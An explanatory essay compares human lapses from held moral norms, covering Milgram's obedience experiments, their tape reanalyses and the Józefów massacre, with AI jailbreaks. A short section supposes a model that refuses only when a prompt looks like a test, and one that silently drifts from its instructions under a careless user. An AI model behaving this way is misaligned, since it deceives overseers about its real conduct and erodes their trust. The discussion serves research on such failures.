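# When ordinary people break moral norms they still hold, and whether AI jailbreaks are the same kind of failure

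## What it means to break a norm one still holds

A moral norm is a rule of right and wrong that members of a community expect one another to keep. People often break rules they sincerely accept because they are under orders, in a hurry, going along with everyone around them, or misled by someone about what they are doing. Psychologists have studied these lapses since the 1920s, and historians have found them in wartime massacres. In the 2020s, a similar-looking failure appeared in AI chatbots. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes talk them into complying. Whether the two failures are the same kind depends first on what it means to hold a norm.

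### Norms and three ways of following them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) treats norms as a group's rules about which behaviour is appropriate, permitted, required or forbidden for its various members. These rules can be unwritten, since social pressure sustains them. "Norm" can also mean, more loosely, what people normally do, and *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes the two senses. A descriptive norm is a belief about what most people do, while an injunctive norm is a belief about what people approve or disapprove of.

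The two can pull in opposite directions, as the same psychologists showed in a hospital parking garage. They either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter, then tucked a handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car. There were no bins. On the littered floor 41% of drivers dropped the handbill, compared with 11% on the clean one. In half the trials, a confederate first walked by and dropped a handbill, which drew the driver's attention to the floor. In those trials 54% of drivers dropped theirs on the littered floor and 6% on the clean one. When the confederate only walked past, the figures were 32% and 14%. Cialdini and his co-authors concluded that a norm steers people mainly while their attention is on it. The widening of the gap was statistically significant, but the rise on the littered floor and the fall on the clean one were not significant individually, so they ran further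 experiments. Americans widely disapprove of littering, but nobody asked these drivers for their views, so it is unknown which of them were breaking a norm they held.

In *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), the social psychologist Herbert Kelman distinguished three ways people respond to social influence. People comply when they go along with others to win a reward or approval, or to escape punishment or disapproval. They identify when they go along to keep up a relationship or role that is part of how they see themselves, as a recruit who wants to be a proper soldier does. They internalise when the behaviour fits their own values. Compliance appears only where the person influencing them can observe it, identification only while the relationship is on their mind, and internalised behaviour whenever the values behind it are relevant.

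Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, describes how he tested the scheme. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. The speaker was presented as having power over the listeners' rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under surveillance by the speaker, one with the speaker only brought to mind, and one with neither. The powerful speaker influenced their answers only under surveillance, the attractive speaker only when they had him in mind, and the credible speaker on all three questionnaires. The study measured opinions on paper, so it leaves open how well internalised values hold up under pressure from someone else.

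An internalised norm is a rule a person follows because they accept it as right, and not only from fear of punishment or hope of approval. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly contrasts this with a driver who loves speed and keeps to 55 miles an hour purely to avoid a ticket, and who would accelerate if there were no police. Kelly also excludes rules people adopt by resolution, such as writing a diary for half an hour a day, and rules they merely know, like a basketball fan who has memorised the rule book but never plays. Being able to recite a rule is therefore weak evidence of having internalised it.

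People can break rules they have internalised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a diner can feel the pull of the rule to tip 20% and still stiff the waiter to save money. Kelman grants that internalised behaviour does not always prevail over competing values and the demands of a situation. Kelly goes further and argues that an internalised norm acts on behaviour directly, without deliberation, so a person will often have to resist it to break it. Research on broken promises suggests the same, though the details remain unclear.

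### Four explanations of one lapse

A situational override is a lapse in which features of the situation lead someone to break a norm they held before and still hold afterwards. The difficulty is that other histories end in the same act. Suppose a driver, late for work, drops the handbill on a filthy garage floor. She may never have minded litter. She may have minded once, until years of dirty garages persuaded her that tidying up was the cleaners' business. She may have kept her rubbish to herself all these years only because other people could see her, and today nobody can. Or she may care about litter, and the hurry and the state of the floor got the better of her. An observer who could follow her for a while would expect something like this:

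| Explanation | Her view beforehand | As she drops it | Next day, alone on a clean floor | Her view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never held the norm | Indifferent | No hesitation | Litters if convenient | Unchanged, no regret |
| Gave the norm up | Disapproved once, no longer does | Little hesitation | Litters if convenient | Defends the act |
| Obeyed outwardly only | Disapproves in company | Checks for witnesses | Litters, unless someone comes | Worries that somebody saw |
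| Situational override | Disapproves, in private too | Often hesitates or makes an excuse | Takes the handbill home | Still disapproves, and regrets it |

All of these signs can mislead. What people say about right and wrong is the easiest to collect and perhaps the least reliable. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May, who ran a large study of children's character at Teachers College, Columbia University, wrote paper tests that asked, for instance, whether a pupil had a duty to report a classmate for cheating. In *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1927), they did not assume that pupils who scored well would behave well, and even allowed that what a man does may reveal his knowledge of right and wrong better than what he says. But if conduct were the only evidence of a norm, anyone who broke a norm would count as never having held it, and there would be no overrides. It is therefore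 sensible to look at how a person acts on other days and in other places before deciding what one act meant.

A return to good behaviour is better evidence that someone still holds a norm, but people who merely obey it also behave well again once they are watched. Time's *Cheater Children* reports that 3% of 245 children in a Manhattan public school cheated even when instructors watched them closely. We can infer almost nothing from this about how many of the other 97% thought cheating was wrong. An observer has to vary the surveillance and the pressure separately, much as Kelman did with his questionnaires.

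Signs of conflict are evidence of an override, but their absence is not evidence against one. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, the philosopher John Doris (1998) considers two explanations for why people in a hurry walk past someone in need. Haste may overwhelm their wish to help, or it may keep them from noticing that anyone needs help. The driver who never registers the handbill as litter will not hesitate, but may be mortified when a colleague mentions it.

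Writers on norms disagree about what guilt indicates. Kelly quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who lists guilt among the inner sanctions that mark an internalised norm. Kelman hypothesises that someone who has harmed others will mainly feel fear of the consequences if they had only been complying, guilt if they had failed a role they identify with, and regret if they had gone against their own values. He reports that Nancy Adler's doctoral research, on women undergoing abortion, largely confirmed several of his hypotheses. If he is right, guilt shows that the person was not merely obeying outwardly, but not whether they were attached to the rule or to being the sort of person who keeps it.

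### Character and situation

How often we should expect people to break norms they still hold depends on how closely their conduct follows their character, which psychologists and philosophers have debated for decades. The debate goes back to Hartshorne and May, who reported in 1928 that the correlation between a child's honesty in one situation and in another was only about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Knowing that a child had not cheated on a test did little to predict whether that child would lie or steal.

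Doris built a philosophical case on findings of this sort, opening with a 1972 experiment by Isen and Levin. Of 16 people who found a planted dime in a payphone, 14 stopped to help a passer-by who had dropped a folder of papers, while only one of the 25 who found no dime did. Doris concludes that differences in behaviour owe more to situations than to people's dispositions, and that the same person has both good and bad dispositions. He also sees little reason to credit people with broad traits, such as honesty, that hold up across varied situations, though he accepts that they have "local" traits, such as honesty at the office. The dime experiment is weak evidence, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) mentions trouble in replicating it, though many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. Notre Dame Philosophical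 Reviews' *Lack of Character*, a review of Doris's 2002 book of that title, takes him to mean that robust traits are much rarer than we think, not that nobody has them.

Doris is sceptical about how people will behave, but he does not dispute that they hold their values. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, about two thirds of participants went on to what they took to be the strongest electric shock. Doris writes that the participants seem to have had the right attitudes, but that a misguided sense of obligation, or intimidation, overrode them. His everyday example is someone whose spouse is out of town and who is invited to dinner by a colleague with whom he has long been flirting. A prudent person declines because he doubts that he will act on his commitment to fidelity once he has been drinking, even though he does not doubt the commitment itself.

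Critics of personality psychology had long argued that measures of personality rarely correlate with behaviour above 0.30 or 0.40, and had inferred that behaviour depends mostly on the situation. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted the results of the classic situational experiments to the same scale and found effects of about the same size. Funder gives the figures in *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter in a W. W. Norton textbook. Hurry reduced helping with an effect size of 0.39, the number of bystanders reduced it with an effect size of 0.38, and two of Milgram's variations had effects of 0.36 and 0.42. A later review put the typical situational effect in social psychology at 0.21. Funder adds that 0.40 is not small, because by a standard conversion, (1 + r)/2, it means predicting correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

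Funder is a party to the dispute, and his comparison proves less than it seems to. Each of those coefficients measures the effect of changing one feature of the experiment, such as how close the victim sat. It leaves out the effect of whatever every version had in common, such as a scientist giving orders. A setting that pushed everyone equally hard in the same direction would produce no correlation.

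A stronger reply is that people's average conduct is more consistent than their conduct in single situations. If conduct in any two situations correlates at r, a person's average over k situations should correlate with their average over k comparable ones at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With Hartshorne and May's 0.20 and ten situations, that is 2/2.8, or about 0.71. Recent data fit this pattern. The handbook chapter *Moral Character* (2025) cites a study in which college students recorded their own honesty, compassion and fairness for nine days. Their averages in one half of the period correlated with those in the other at between 0.66 and 0.97. People tend to describe themselves favourably, but a study that coded snippets of people's speech also found correlations above 0.47, and the chapter concludes that radical scepticism about moral character is not well supported. However, the students were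 recording ordinary days, when nobody was ordering them to hurt anyone. The evidence is therefore consistent with some people being reliably more honest than others over a year, but it gives little assurance about how any one of them will act under pressure on a particular day.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any sort of text, and it has learned dangerous as well as harmless information because the text contained both. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and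 ratings of its replies, which makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. Safety training is the stage that teaches the model, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. It usually changes how the model responds to requests for dangerous knowledge without removing the knowledge itself.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed from one conversation to the next, but the prompt varies. The prompt is all the text the model receives, including the operator's instructions and the conversation so far. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to do what its training taught it to refuse, without changing the model itself. Someone with access to the weights can instead train the refusals away, but that looks more like a person giving up a norm than breaking one they still hold.

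In the comparison with human lapses, refusal training corresponds to the norm, the prompt to the situation, and the jailbreak to the lapse. Doris's two readings of the hurried passer-by also have rough counterparts. Another trained aim may outweigh refusal, or the request may differ so much from the training examples that it doesn't trigger a refusal.

The tests carry over unevenly to models. An experimenter can put a harmful request plainly to a model before and after a successful jailbreak and get a refusal both times. But with fixed weights and a fresh conversation, the return to refusing is close to automatic, whereas a person remembers what they did and may be changed by it. Regret has no obvious counterpart in a system that, without some form of memory, begins each conversation with no trace of the last. An experimenter can still look for the difference Kelman studied in 1958. A model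 that refused only when the prompt looked like a test would resemble the driver who holds on to her litter only when she has company, and one that refused only while answering as a helpful assistant would be closer to identification. Changing the apparent audience and the assigned role, one at a time, would help distinguish these from a refusal that holds wherever the harm is the same.

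## Milgram's shock experiments

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran 23 versions of an experiment with a total of 780 people. In each version, a scientist told a volunteer to give a stranger electric shocks, and Milgram changed the audience and the roles roughly one at a time. He thought the moral principle closest to universal acceptance was that nobody should make a helpless and harmless person suffer, and he wanted to see whether people would break it when told to.

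### The procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports the first version of the experiment. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from the New Haven area, including postal clerks, teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. He offered them $4.50 to take part in what he said was a study of memory, and told them they could keep the money whatever happened. Each man met a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered accountant of 47, who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner, but both slips said "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner. He sat in the next room with his arms strapped and an electrode on his wrist, and the experimenter told him that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent tissue damage.

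The participant then sat at a machine with 30 switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels went from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He received a real 45-volt shock to convince him that the machine worked. He read out word pairs and tested the learner on them. For every wrong answer, he had to announce the voltage, press the switch and move up one step. The learner followed a script with about three wrong answers to each right one, and received no shocks.

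In this version the learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 and then fell silent, and the experimenter told the participant to count silence as a wrong answer. In most later versions the participant could hear the learner, who complained of pain at 120 volts, demanded to be let out at 150, was screaming by 270 and went quiet after 330.

When a participant balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in a fixed order: "Please continue", "The experiment requires that you continue", "It is absolutely essential that you continue", and "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the participant still refused after the fourth, the session ended. Nobody threatened him or penalized him for refusing.

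Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment predicted that, on average, 1.2% of people would go to 450 volts, and none predicted more than 3%. Milgram reported in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that he later asked 110 psychiatrists, students and middle-class adults what they would do themselves, and that every one expected to stop before the end. The psychiatrists thought that about one person in a thousand would go to 450 volts.

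Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five stopped after 300, four after 315, and the other five after shocks of between 330 and 375 volts.

### Was it a norm they held?

Milgram did not ask his participants beforehand whether they thought it wrong to shock a protesting man. The 110 people who expected to refuse are indirect evidence that such a norm was common, though it is easy to predict one's own refusal in a lecture hall. Better evidence comes from a version in which participants chose the voltage themselves, and only one of 40 went to the maximum. Hardly anyone chose to do what most did under instruction, so the obedient participants were probably not simply indifferent or cruel.

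Many participants were also visibly miserable. In the first version they sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 laughed nervously, and three had fits of laughter they could not control. An observer described a businessman who came in smiling and within 20 minutes was twitching and close to collapse. He muttered "Oh God, let's stop it" but went on to 450 volts.

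Milgram took the tension as a sign of conflict, since a man who cared nothing for the learner would have had little to be tense about. The tension is good but not conclusive evidence, because screams upset people whatever their moral views, and some of the strain may have come from the prospect of defying the experimenter to his face. Obedient participants remembered being slightly more tense at their worst moment than defiant ones did, which could mean that they were acting against their values or merely that they had sat through more of the experiment. Their remarks help to separate these explanations. Some called the experiment senseless, or objected to shocking a man who wanted to stop, and still pressed the next switch. Their distress and disapproval together strongly suggest that they still held the norm they were breaking.

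Other participants do not fit this description. Milgram noted that some stayed calm throughout. Gibson (2019), in *Obedience without orders*, transcribed the tape of a man who had to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate to deliver the shocks. The learner said repeatedly that he wanted no more. The man responded only by asking about the procedure, and he continued to 450 volts without objecting. He may have held the norm only weakly, the situation may not have activated it, or he may not have believed the learner's protests were real.

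Participants' doubts about whether the shocks were real are a serious problem for the whole series. Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, participants in the first version believed in the shocks, and they rated the pain of the last ones at 13.42 on average on a 14-point scale. Gina Perry, a psychologist who has worked through Milgram's archive at Yale, found that participants who believed the pain was real were about two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. If some of those who went to 450 volts knew the shocks were fake, they broke no norm, and the usual account overstates how many people will hurt a stranger when told to. But participants reported their beliefs after the session, when those who had obeyed had a reason to say they had suspected a trick. The gap between believers and doubters is therefore probably exaggerated, though I doubt that such excuses account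 for all of it.

It is also hard to tell whether participants still held the norm afterwards. When the experimenter called a halt, many obedient participants sighed with relief or mopped their brows, and some shook their heads, apparently in regret. Others said the learner was so stupid and stubborn that he deserved the shocks. The psychologist Albert Bandura later called this kind of reasoning moral disengagement, in which people avoid blaming themselves for breaking a standard they still hold. Soon afterwards the learner walked in unharmed and the experimenter told obedient participants that their behaviour was entirely normal, so whatever they felt a month later, they already knew they had hurt nobody.

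### What changed the result

Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of the 23 versions, leaving out two in which going to 450 volts meant disobeying the experimenter. Of 740 participants, 323 went to the end, or 43.6%. Defiance was therefore more common than obedience in the series as a whole, and the rate varied enormously from one version to another:

| What the participant faced | Went to 450 volts |
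|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in the next room, protesting and screaming | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Participant has to force the learner's hand onto the plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Experimenter leaves the room, and leaves a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
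| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| A fellow teacher presses the switches | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

Except where noted, the learner in these versions sat in the next room and his protests came through the wall, so the 62.5% figure is the baseline. The samples are small, so modest differences between versions mean little. Milgram once ran the same script with two different pairs of actors, and 65% went to the end with one pair and 50% with the other. Moving the experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, an industrial city nearby, gave 47.5%. The setting had no reliable effect in the pooled analysis, though textbooks often cite the Bridgeport result as proof that prestige matters.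 Milgram tested women in one version, and they obeyed at the same rate as the men in the first version.

The drop in obedience when the experimenter left the room is much too large to be due to chance. Much of the obedience looks like what Kelman called compliance, which lasts only while the person giving the instructions can see what one does. People can still obey instructions given by telephone in other settings, as the nurses did in Charles Hofling's hospital study, but those nurses were doing their jobs in their own workplace.

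The other teachers worked for Milgram. When they refused to continue, obedience fell from 62.5% to 10%, but when they encouraged the participant, it rose by only ten points. Most participants may have already wanted to stop and needed someone to show them that they could. Or seeing two people refuse may have convinced them that the experiment had gone wrong. Milgram's design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

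Moving the learner closer also gave people a reason to stop. Milgram suggested that a participant in another room knows he is causing pain but does not feel it. One man said he began to forget anyone was there, even though he could hear the learner. In an early trial where the learner was dimly visible through glass, some participants turned their heads away and kept pressing the switches, which suggests they objected to what they were doing.

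### Replications

No university would now let a researcher put people through the full procedure. In 2009, the American psychologist Jerry Burger therefore stopped his version at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. Seventy per cent of his participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in the version of Milgram's experiment that he copied. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) also stopped at 150 volts, and 90% of their 80 participants got that far.

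Both results suggest that obedience has changed less since Milgram's time than people like to think. But not everyone who continues past the first demand to stop goes on to the end. In the version that Burger copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants continued past that point, at 150 volts, and 26 reached 450, so about a fifth of those who continued refused later. Both replications also used an actor and a fake machine, so doubt remains about whether participants believed the shocks were real.

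### What the tapes add

Yale keeps audio recordings of most of the sessions, and in the past fifteen years or so researchers have listened to them closely. They found that the experimenter often departed from his script, reassuring and arguing with participants in ways Milgram did not report. They also found that the most commanding prod, which told participants they had no other choice, hardly worked. Gibson counted 23 participants who heard it in two versions of the experiment. Only two gave any further shocks, and only one of those went to 450 volts. In Burger's replication, nobody continued after hearing it.

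David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University in Britain, studied 140 sessions. In the university's *'Please continue'*, he reports that the experimenter used those two words nearly three times as often as all the other prods combined. They almost always worked. When the experimenter tried arguments, participants tended to leave. In one session a woman gave a 405-volt shock, heard nothing from a learner who had been screaming, and asked whether he was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and after a silence she announced 420 volts.

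The order of the prods makes both findings harder to interpret. The experimenter could use the fourth prod only on the most determined people, those who had already resisted three times, but used "Please continue" at the first sign of doubt. We would expect "Please continue" to succeed more often even if the wording made no difference.

Kaposi and David Sumeghy then examined whether obedient participants had followed the rest of their instructions. Petrova (2026) describes their 2026 paper in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*. For each shock, the teacher had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Kaposi and Sumeghy coded 136 recordings from four versions close to the standard one. Obedient participants skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of these five-step sequences,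 and none followed the procedure throughout. Those who eventually refused broke the procedure in 30.6% of the sequences they completed.

The comparison of 48.4% with 30.6% is not quite fair, because violations were rare early on and became more common as the protests grew, and only obedient participants stayed for all of the later shocks. A more telling difference is that obedient participants read the next question over the learner's protests in 28.7% of the sequences in which he protested, compared with only 9.4% for defiant participants. A learner who could not hear the question was bound to get it wrong and receive another shock. The experimenter rarely corrected participants' violations.

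### Why did they go on?

Milgram explained this obedience by what he called the agentic state. He argued that a person who enters the service of an authority comes to see himself as an instrument for carrying out someone else's wishes and stops feeling responsible for what he does. The person keeps his moral sense but applies it to how well he is doing what the authority expects of him. This would explain why 37 of 40 participants carried on reading out the questions when a fellow teacher pressed the switches. It would also explain why many participants told Milgram that they were only doing what they had been told. But people who have just done something shameful often say this, whatever they were thinking at the time.

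Recordings of the sessions count against Milgram's theory that obedient participants entered an "agentic state", in which they handed over responsibility and their conscience turned to doing the job well. Milgram wrote that participants read the word pairs with exquisite articulation and pressed the switches with great care, but Kaposi and Sumeghy found that the most obedient ones read over screams and forgot to announce the voltage. The participants' distress is also a problem for the theory, because it is hard to see why someone who had handed over responsibility would be close to collapse. Milgram could reply that these participants had only partly entered the agentic state, but then it is doubtful how much of the obedience the state explains.

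A rival theory is engaged followership, which Alexander Haslam, Reicher and Birney set out in *Questioning authority*. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and his scientific aims more than with the learner and thought the research worthwhile, not because they were obeying. As evidence, they cite the failure of the fourth prod and the finding that obedience across Milgram's versions rises and falls with how far each version encourages people to identify with the experimenter. To avoid the problem of the prods' fixed order, they devised a task with no victim, in which participants had to choose insulting words for pictures of increasingly pleasant groups of people. Each participant saw only one prod. Those who read that the experiment required them to continue kept going longer than the others, including those who read that they had no choice.

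This theory is best at explaining why an absent experimenter, or a learner who is a friend, makes such a difference. It explains individual participants less well. Gibson reports a study of Milgram's post-experiment interviews by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, who found that few participants gave the reasons expected of engaged followers. People committed to a study of memory would presumably have let the learner hear the questions. The insulting-words task isolates the wording of the prods, but calling a family in a photograph lazy is very different from giving a man electric shocks.

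Kaposi explains the obedience as coercion without threats. He argues that by saying "Please continue", the experimenter dismissed each of the participants' worries as if they had not spoken, and that they could not resist what they did not recognise as an attack. In their joint paper, he and Sumeghy add that the experimenter's silence while the memory test broke down trapped people in a situation where the stated rules no longer applied and only the shocks were still expected. This account fits the participants' misery better than willing service to science does, and it also fits the fall in obedience when the experimenter left.

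Milgram never ran a version in which the experimenter insisted on every step of the procedure, so nobody knows whether the experimenter's silence when people broke the rules had any effect. Kaposi and Sumeghy accept that the recordings cannot show whether people broke the rules out of anxiety, forgetfulness or a wish to get it over with. Calling a polite phrase from a man who cannot punish anyone "coercion" also risks stretching the word until it is hard to distinguish from ordinary social pressure.

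I think a more modest part of Milgram's theory holds up better than any of the three. He listed several "binding factors" that keep people in place even when they want to leave: politeness, the promise to help, and the awkwardness of walking out. These factors can work without any change in a person's sense of responsibility or any enthusiasm for science. They would weaken when the experimenter went away or when somebody else walked out first. They would also make a mild request harder to refuse than a rude order, because a rude order gives people an excuse to take offence. They do not explain the man who forced down the learner's hand without objecting. Gibson is probably right that in that man's case the authority of the setting was enough without any orders.

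### Real shocks

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has removed the deception. In her experiments, two participants take turns as "agent" and "victim", and the agent is ordered to give or withhold real, mildly painful shocks. The victim agrees beforehand to a level of pain they can tolerate. The researchers can count how many orders each agent refuses.

Much of this work measures the sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's actions and their effects. In the experiments, a participant presses a key, hears a beep a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they feel they caused the result. Caspar and her colleagues found in earlier studies that people under orders judge it to be longer than when they choose freely, and report feeling less responsible. This is the best evidence that Milgram was partly right, though it concerns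 a small distortion in the perception of time and not the disappearance of responsibility.

Le and Caspar (2026), in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, used this method to test engaged followership. Seventy people of varied nationalities in Ghent each received 96 orders as agent, 64 of them to shock a victim whose hand they watched twitch on a screen. On average, participants withheld an ordered shock in 22.4% of trials, with a range from none to 69.2%. Le and Caspar then split them at the median of a questionnaire on how strongly they identified with the experimenter. The two halves did not differ in how often they refused, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference over a difference by about five to one.

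This is a problem for engaged followership but doesn't refute it. Le and Caspar chose their sample size to detect a large effect and could have missed a modest one. They measured identification after the task, when people who had obeyed might have persuaded themselves that they liked the experimenter. The moral stakes were also lower than in Milgram's experiments, because the victim had consented, could withdraw and would soon take a turn giving shocks. But Le and Caspar note that several other studies with real shocks found no link between identification and obedience either. They cite a Milgram-style experiment by Tomasz Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues in which people obeyed just as often when they thought they were helping a commercial marketing test as when they thought they were helping science.

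Causing pain, rather than following orders, may have weakened participants' sense of control. They underestimated the gap by an average of 107.5 milliseconds when they refused to shock and 76.5 when they obeyed an order to shock, so refusing seemed to go with a stronger sense of control. But when they obeyed an order *not* to shock, they underestimated it by 99.7 milliseconds, about the same as when they refused. This experiment had no trials in which people chose freely, which would have helped to separate the effect of causing pain from that of following orders.

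Brain recordings offer some evidence about whether the norm was active. Le and Caspar measured a rhythm over the front of the head that tends to strengthen when people face conflicting demands or pay close attention. It was stronger after an order to shock than after an order not to. They read this as a sign of conflict, which would match the sweating and stuttering Milgram saw in New Haven. However, an earlier study with the same method found a tendency in the opposite direction.

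In most obedience studies, some people obey and others refuse in the same situation. The psychologist Thomas Blass, quoted in Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*, inferred from this that people must differ in how readily they obey. In the Ghent experiment, people who placed more weight on respect for authority refused less often, and people who felt more responsible for the outcome refused more often. The link with responsibility was fragile. The simple correlation was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and the link was only just significant in a model with other factors. Participants rated their responsibility at 71 out of 100 on average, so most of them did not see themselves as mere instruments. Other researchers have found that on the Yale tapes, defiant participants began objecting earlier than obedient ones.

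### Robbins on the tapes and AI

In *Milgram's subjects were never aligned* (2026), Hollis Robbins draws a lesson about AI from Kaposi and Sumeghy's findings. AI developers call a system "aligned" when it does what people want, and Robbins asks what the obedient participants were aligned with. She calls them the least obedient people in the room because they gave every shock but ignored much of the procedure that was supposed to justify the shocks. She compares the experimenter's opening instructions to the early part of a prompt. The instruction sheet stayed on the desk, but each time a participant skipped a step and the experimenter said nothing, his silence was further evidence of what he really wanted. After enough silences, the instructions no longer guided anyone. She worries that an AI system will likewise follow a tired and careless user as readily as a careful one, without mentioning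 the change.

The figures support part of this. Obedient participants broke the procedure more often than defiant ones, seven of whom followed it perfectly until they stopped. Violations also stayed frequent after the learner fell silent, with more than 60% of obedient participants still getting steps wrong in every remaining sequence. We would expect this if they had learned that the procedure no longer mattered, but exhaustion could also explain it.

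But the average defiant participant also broke the rules in nearly a third of sequences. Robbins writes that no participant continued after the fourth prod, whereas Gibson found two who did. Her description of obedient participants as disobedient assumes that all five steps mattered equally to the experimenter. He prodded people when they stopped giving shocks but not when they forgot to read out the answer, so the obedient participants fully obeyed him in what he visibly cared about.

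Her account of how the instructions lost their influence on participants is a conjecture. Violations rose as the learner's protests grew louder, but stress would produce that pattern even if participants drew no conclusions from the experimenter's silence. The recordings are of people, so they offer no evidence about how a language model weighs early instructions against later parts of a conversation. A researcher could test that much more cleanly than Milgram could have, by keeping a model's instructions fixed and varying only whether the user objects to its first small departures from them.

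## Reserve Police Battalion 101 at Józefów

On 13 July 1942, in the Polish village of Józefów, a battalion of middle-aged German policemen shot about 1,500 Jews, mostly women, children and old people. Milgram believed his experiments helped explain killings like these. Józefów is a hard test of that idea because the battalion's commander had offered that morning to excuse older men who did not feel up to the task, and few accepted.

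### The battalion and its orders

The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the day from the files of prosecutors in Hamburg, who interrogated 210 former members of the battalion in the 1960s and early 1970s. The men belonged to the Order Police, Germany's ordinary uniformed police, which drafted civilians the army thought too old for the front. Browning's *One Day in Jozefow* gives the average age of the rank and file as 39. More than 60% were working-class, many of them dockers and lorry drivers, and about 35% were lower-middle-class, mostly salesmen and clerks. They had grown up before the Nazis came to power, and most came from a city and a class that had been relatively hostile to Nazism. Browning concludes that they knew moral standards other than those of the Nazis.

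About a quarter of the men belonged to the Nazi Party, and most of those had joined in 1937 or later. In *Ordinary Men*, a chapter reprinted from his 1992 book, Browning (2024) finds that share high for men of their background. He suspects that recruiters preferred party members, though no document proves it. The men, though ordinary by the standards of Nazi Germany, may therefore not have been a random sample of Hamburg's population.

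Their commander was Major Wilhelm Trapp, a 53-year-old career policeman whom they called "Papa Trapp". He had joined the Nazi party in 1932, but the SS, the Nazi elite force that ran the police, never admitted him. His orders were to pick out the young Jewish men of Józefów for a labour camp and shoot the rest of the town's Jews. He told his officers the day before. A reserve lieutenant whom Browning calls Buchmann, who owned a timber business, said he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children, and was assigned to escort the labourers to Lublin.

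### 13 July 1942

The trucks set off at about two in the morning. At daybreak the men formed a half-circle around Trapp, who was fighting back tears. He explained what they had to do, said he did not like the orders but they came from above, and suggested that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Two witnesses recalled him adding that the Jews of the village had supported partisans, and another recalled him saying that Jews had instigated the boycott of Germany. Then he said any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out. After a pause, one man did. His captain began to berate him, but Trapp silenced the captain. Ten or twelve others then came forward and handed in their rifles.

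Trapp spent the day in the village, weeping and complaining about his orders, and no witness remembered seeing him at the shooting. The men searched the Jewish quarter with instructions to shoot infants and anybody too weak to walk. They shot the weak but mostly did not shoot the infants, and no officer intervened. The infants were taken to the marketplace with their mothers and later killed.

A doctor then showed the men of First Company how to aim. Several asked their captain for other work and he refused, but others asked the first sergeant, who put them on guard duty. The rest met the trucks at the edge of a forest. Each policeman walked one person into the trees and, at the sergeant's signal, shot that person from behind at point-blank range. Around midday the sergeant released the older men, after several had asked to stop.

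By mid-morning the officers feared that the shooting would not be over by nightfall, and they sent Second Company to join in. A sergeant repeated the offer to his men, and nobody accepted. But several pretended to be busy around the trucks, and others began shooting but could not continue. One stopped after killing an old woman. Another asked to stop after learning that his second victim, a mother with her daughter, was a German Jew from Kassel. A third fired wide on his fourth round, ran into the forest and vomited. Officers excused some men who could not continue or who were deliberately missing their victims. Vodka was passed around, and most of the battalion's shooters continued to the end.

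Browning estimates that 80 to 90% of the men went on to kill and that the rest refused or evaded it. This is an informed guess, because the prosecutors interrogated fewer than half of the battalion and were not trying to count how many men had killed.

### The months afterwards

The men were bitter about what they had done and did not talk about it. But those who had shot all day at Józefów found later killings much easier. The battalion moved to the north of the Lublin district, where it mostly drove people from the ghettos onto trains to the Treblinka extermination camp. It left the worst of the violence to auxiliaries recruited from prisoner-of-war camps. Its patrols also hunted down and shot people who had fled to the forests. Some policemen who had been horrified at Józefów later volunteered for firing squads. Decades later, men asked about the ghetto clearances would say they had only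 been in the police cordon.

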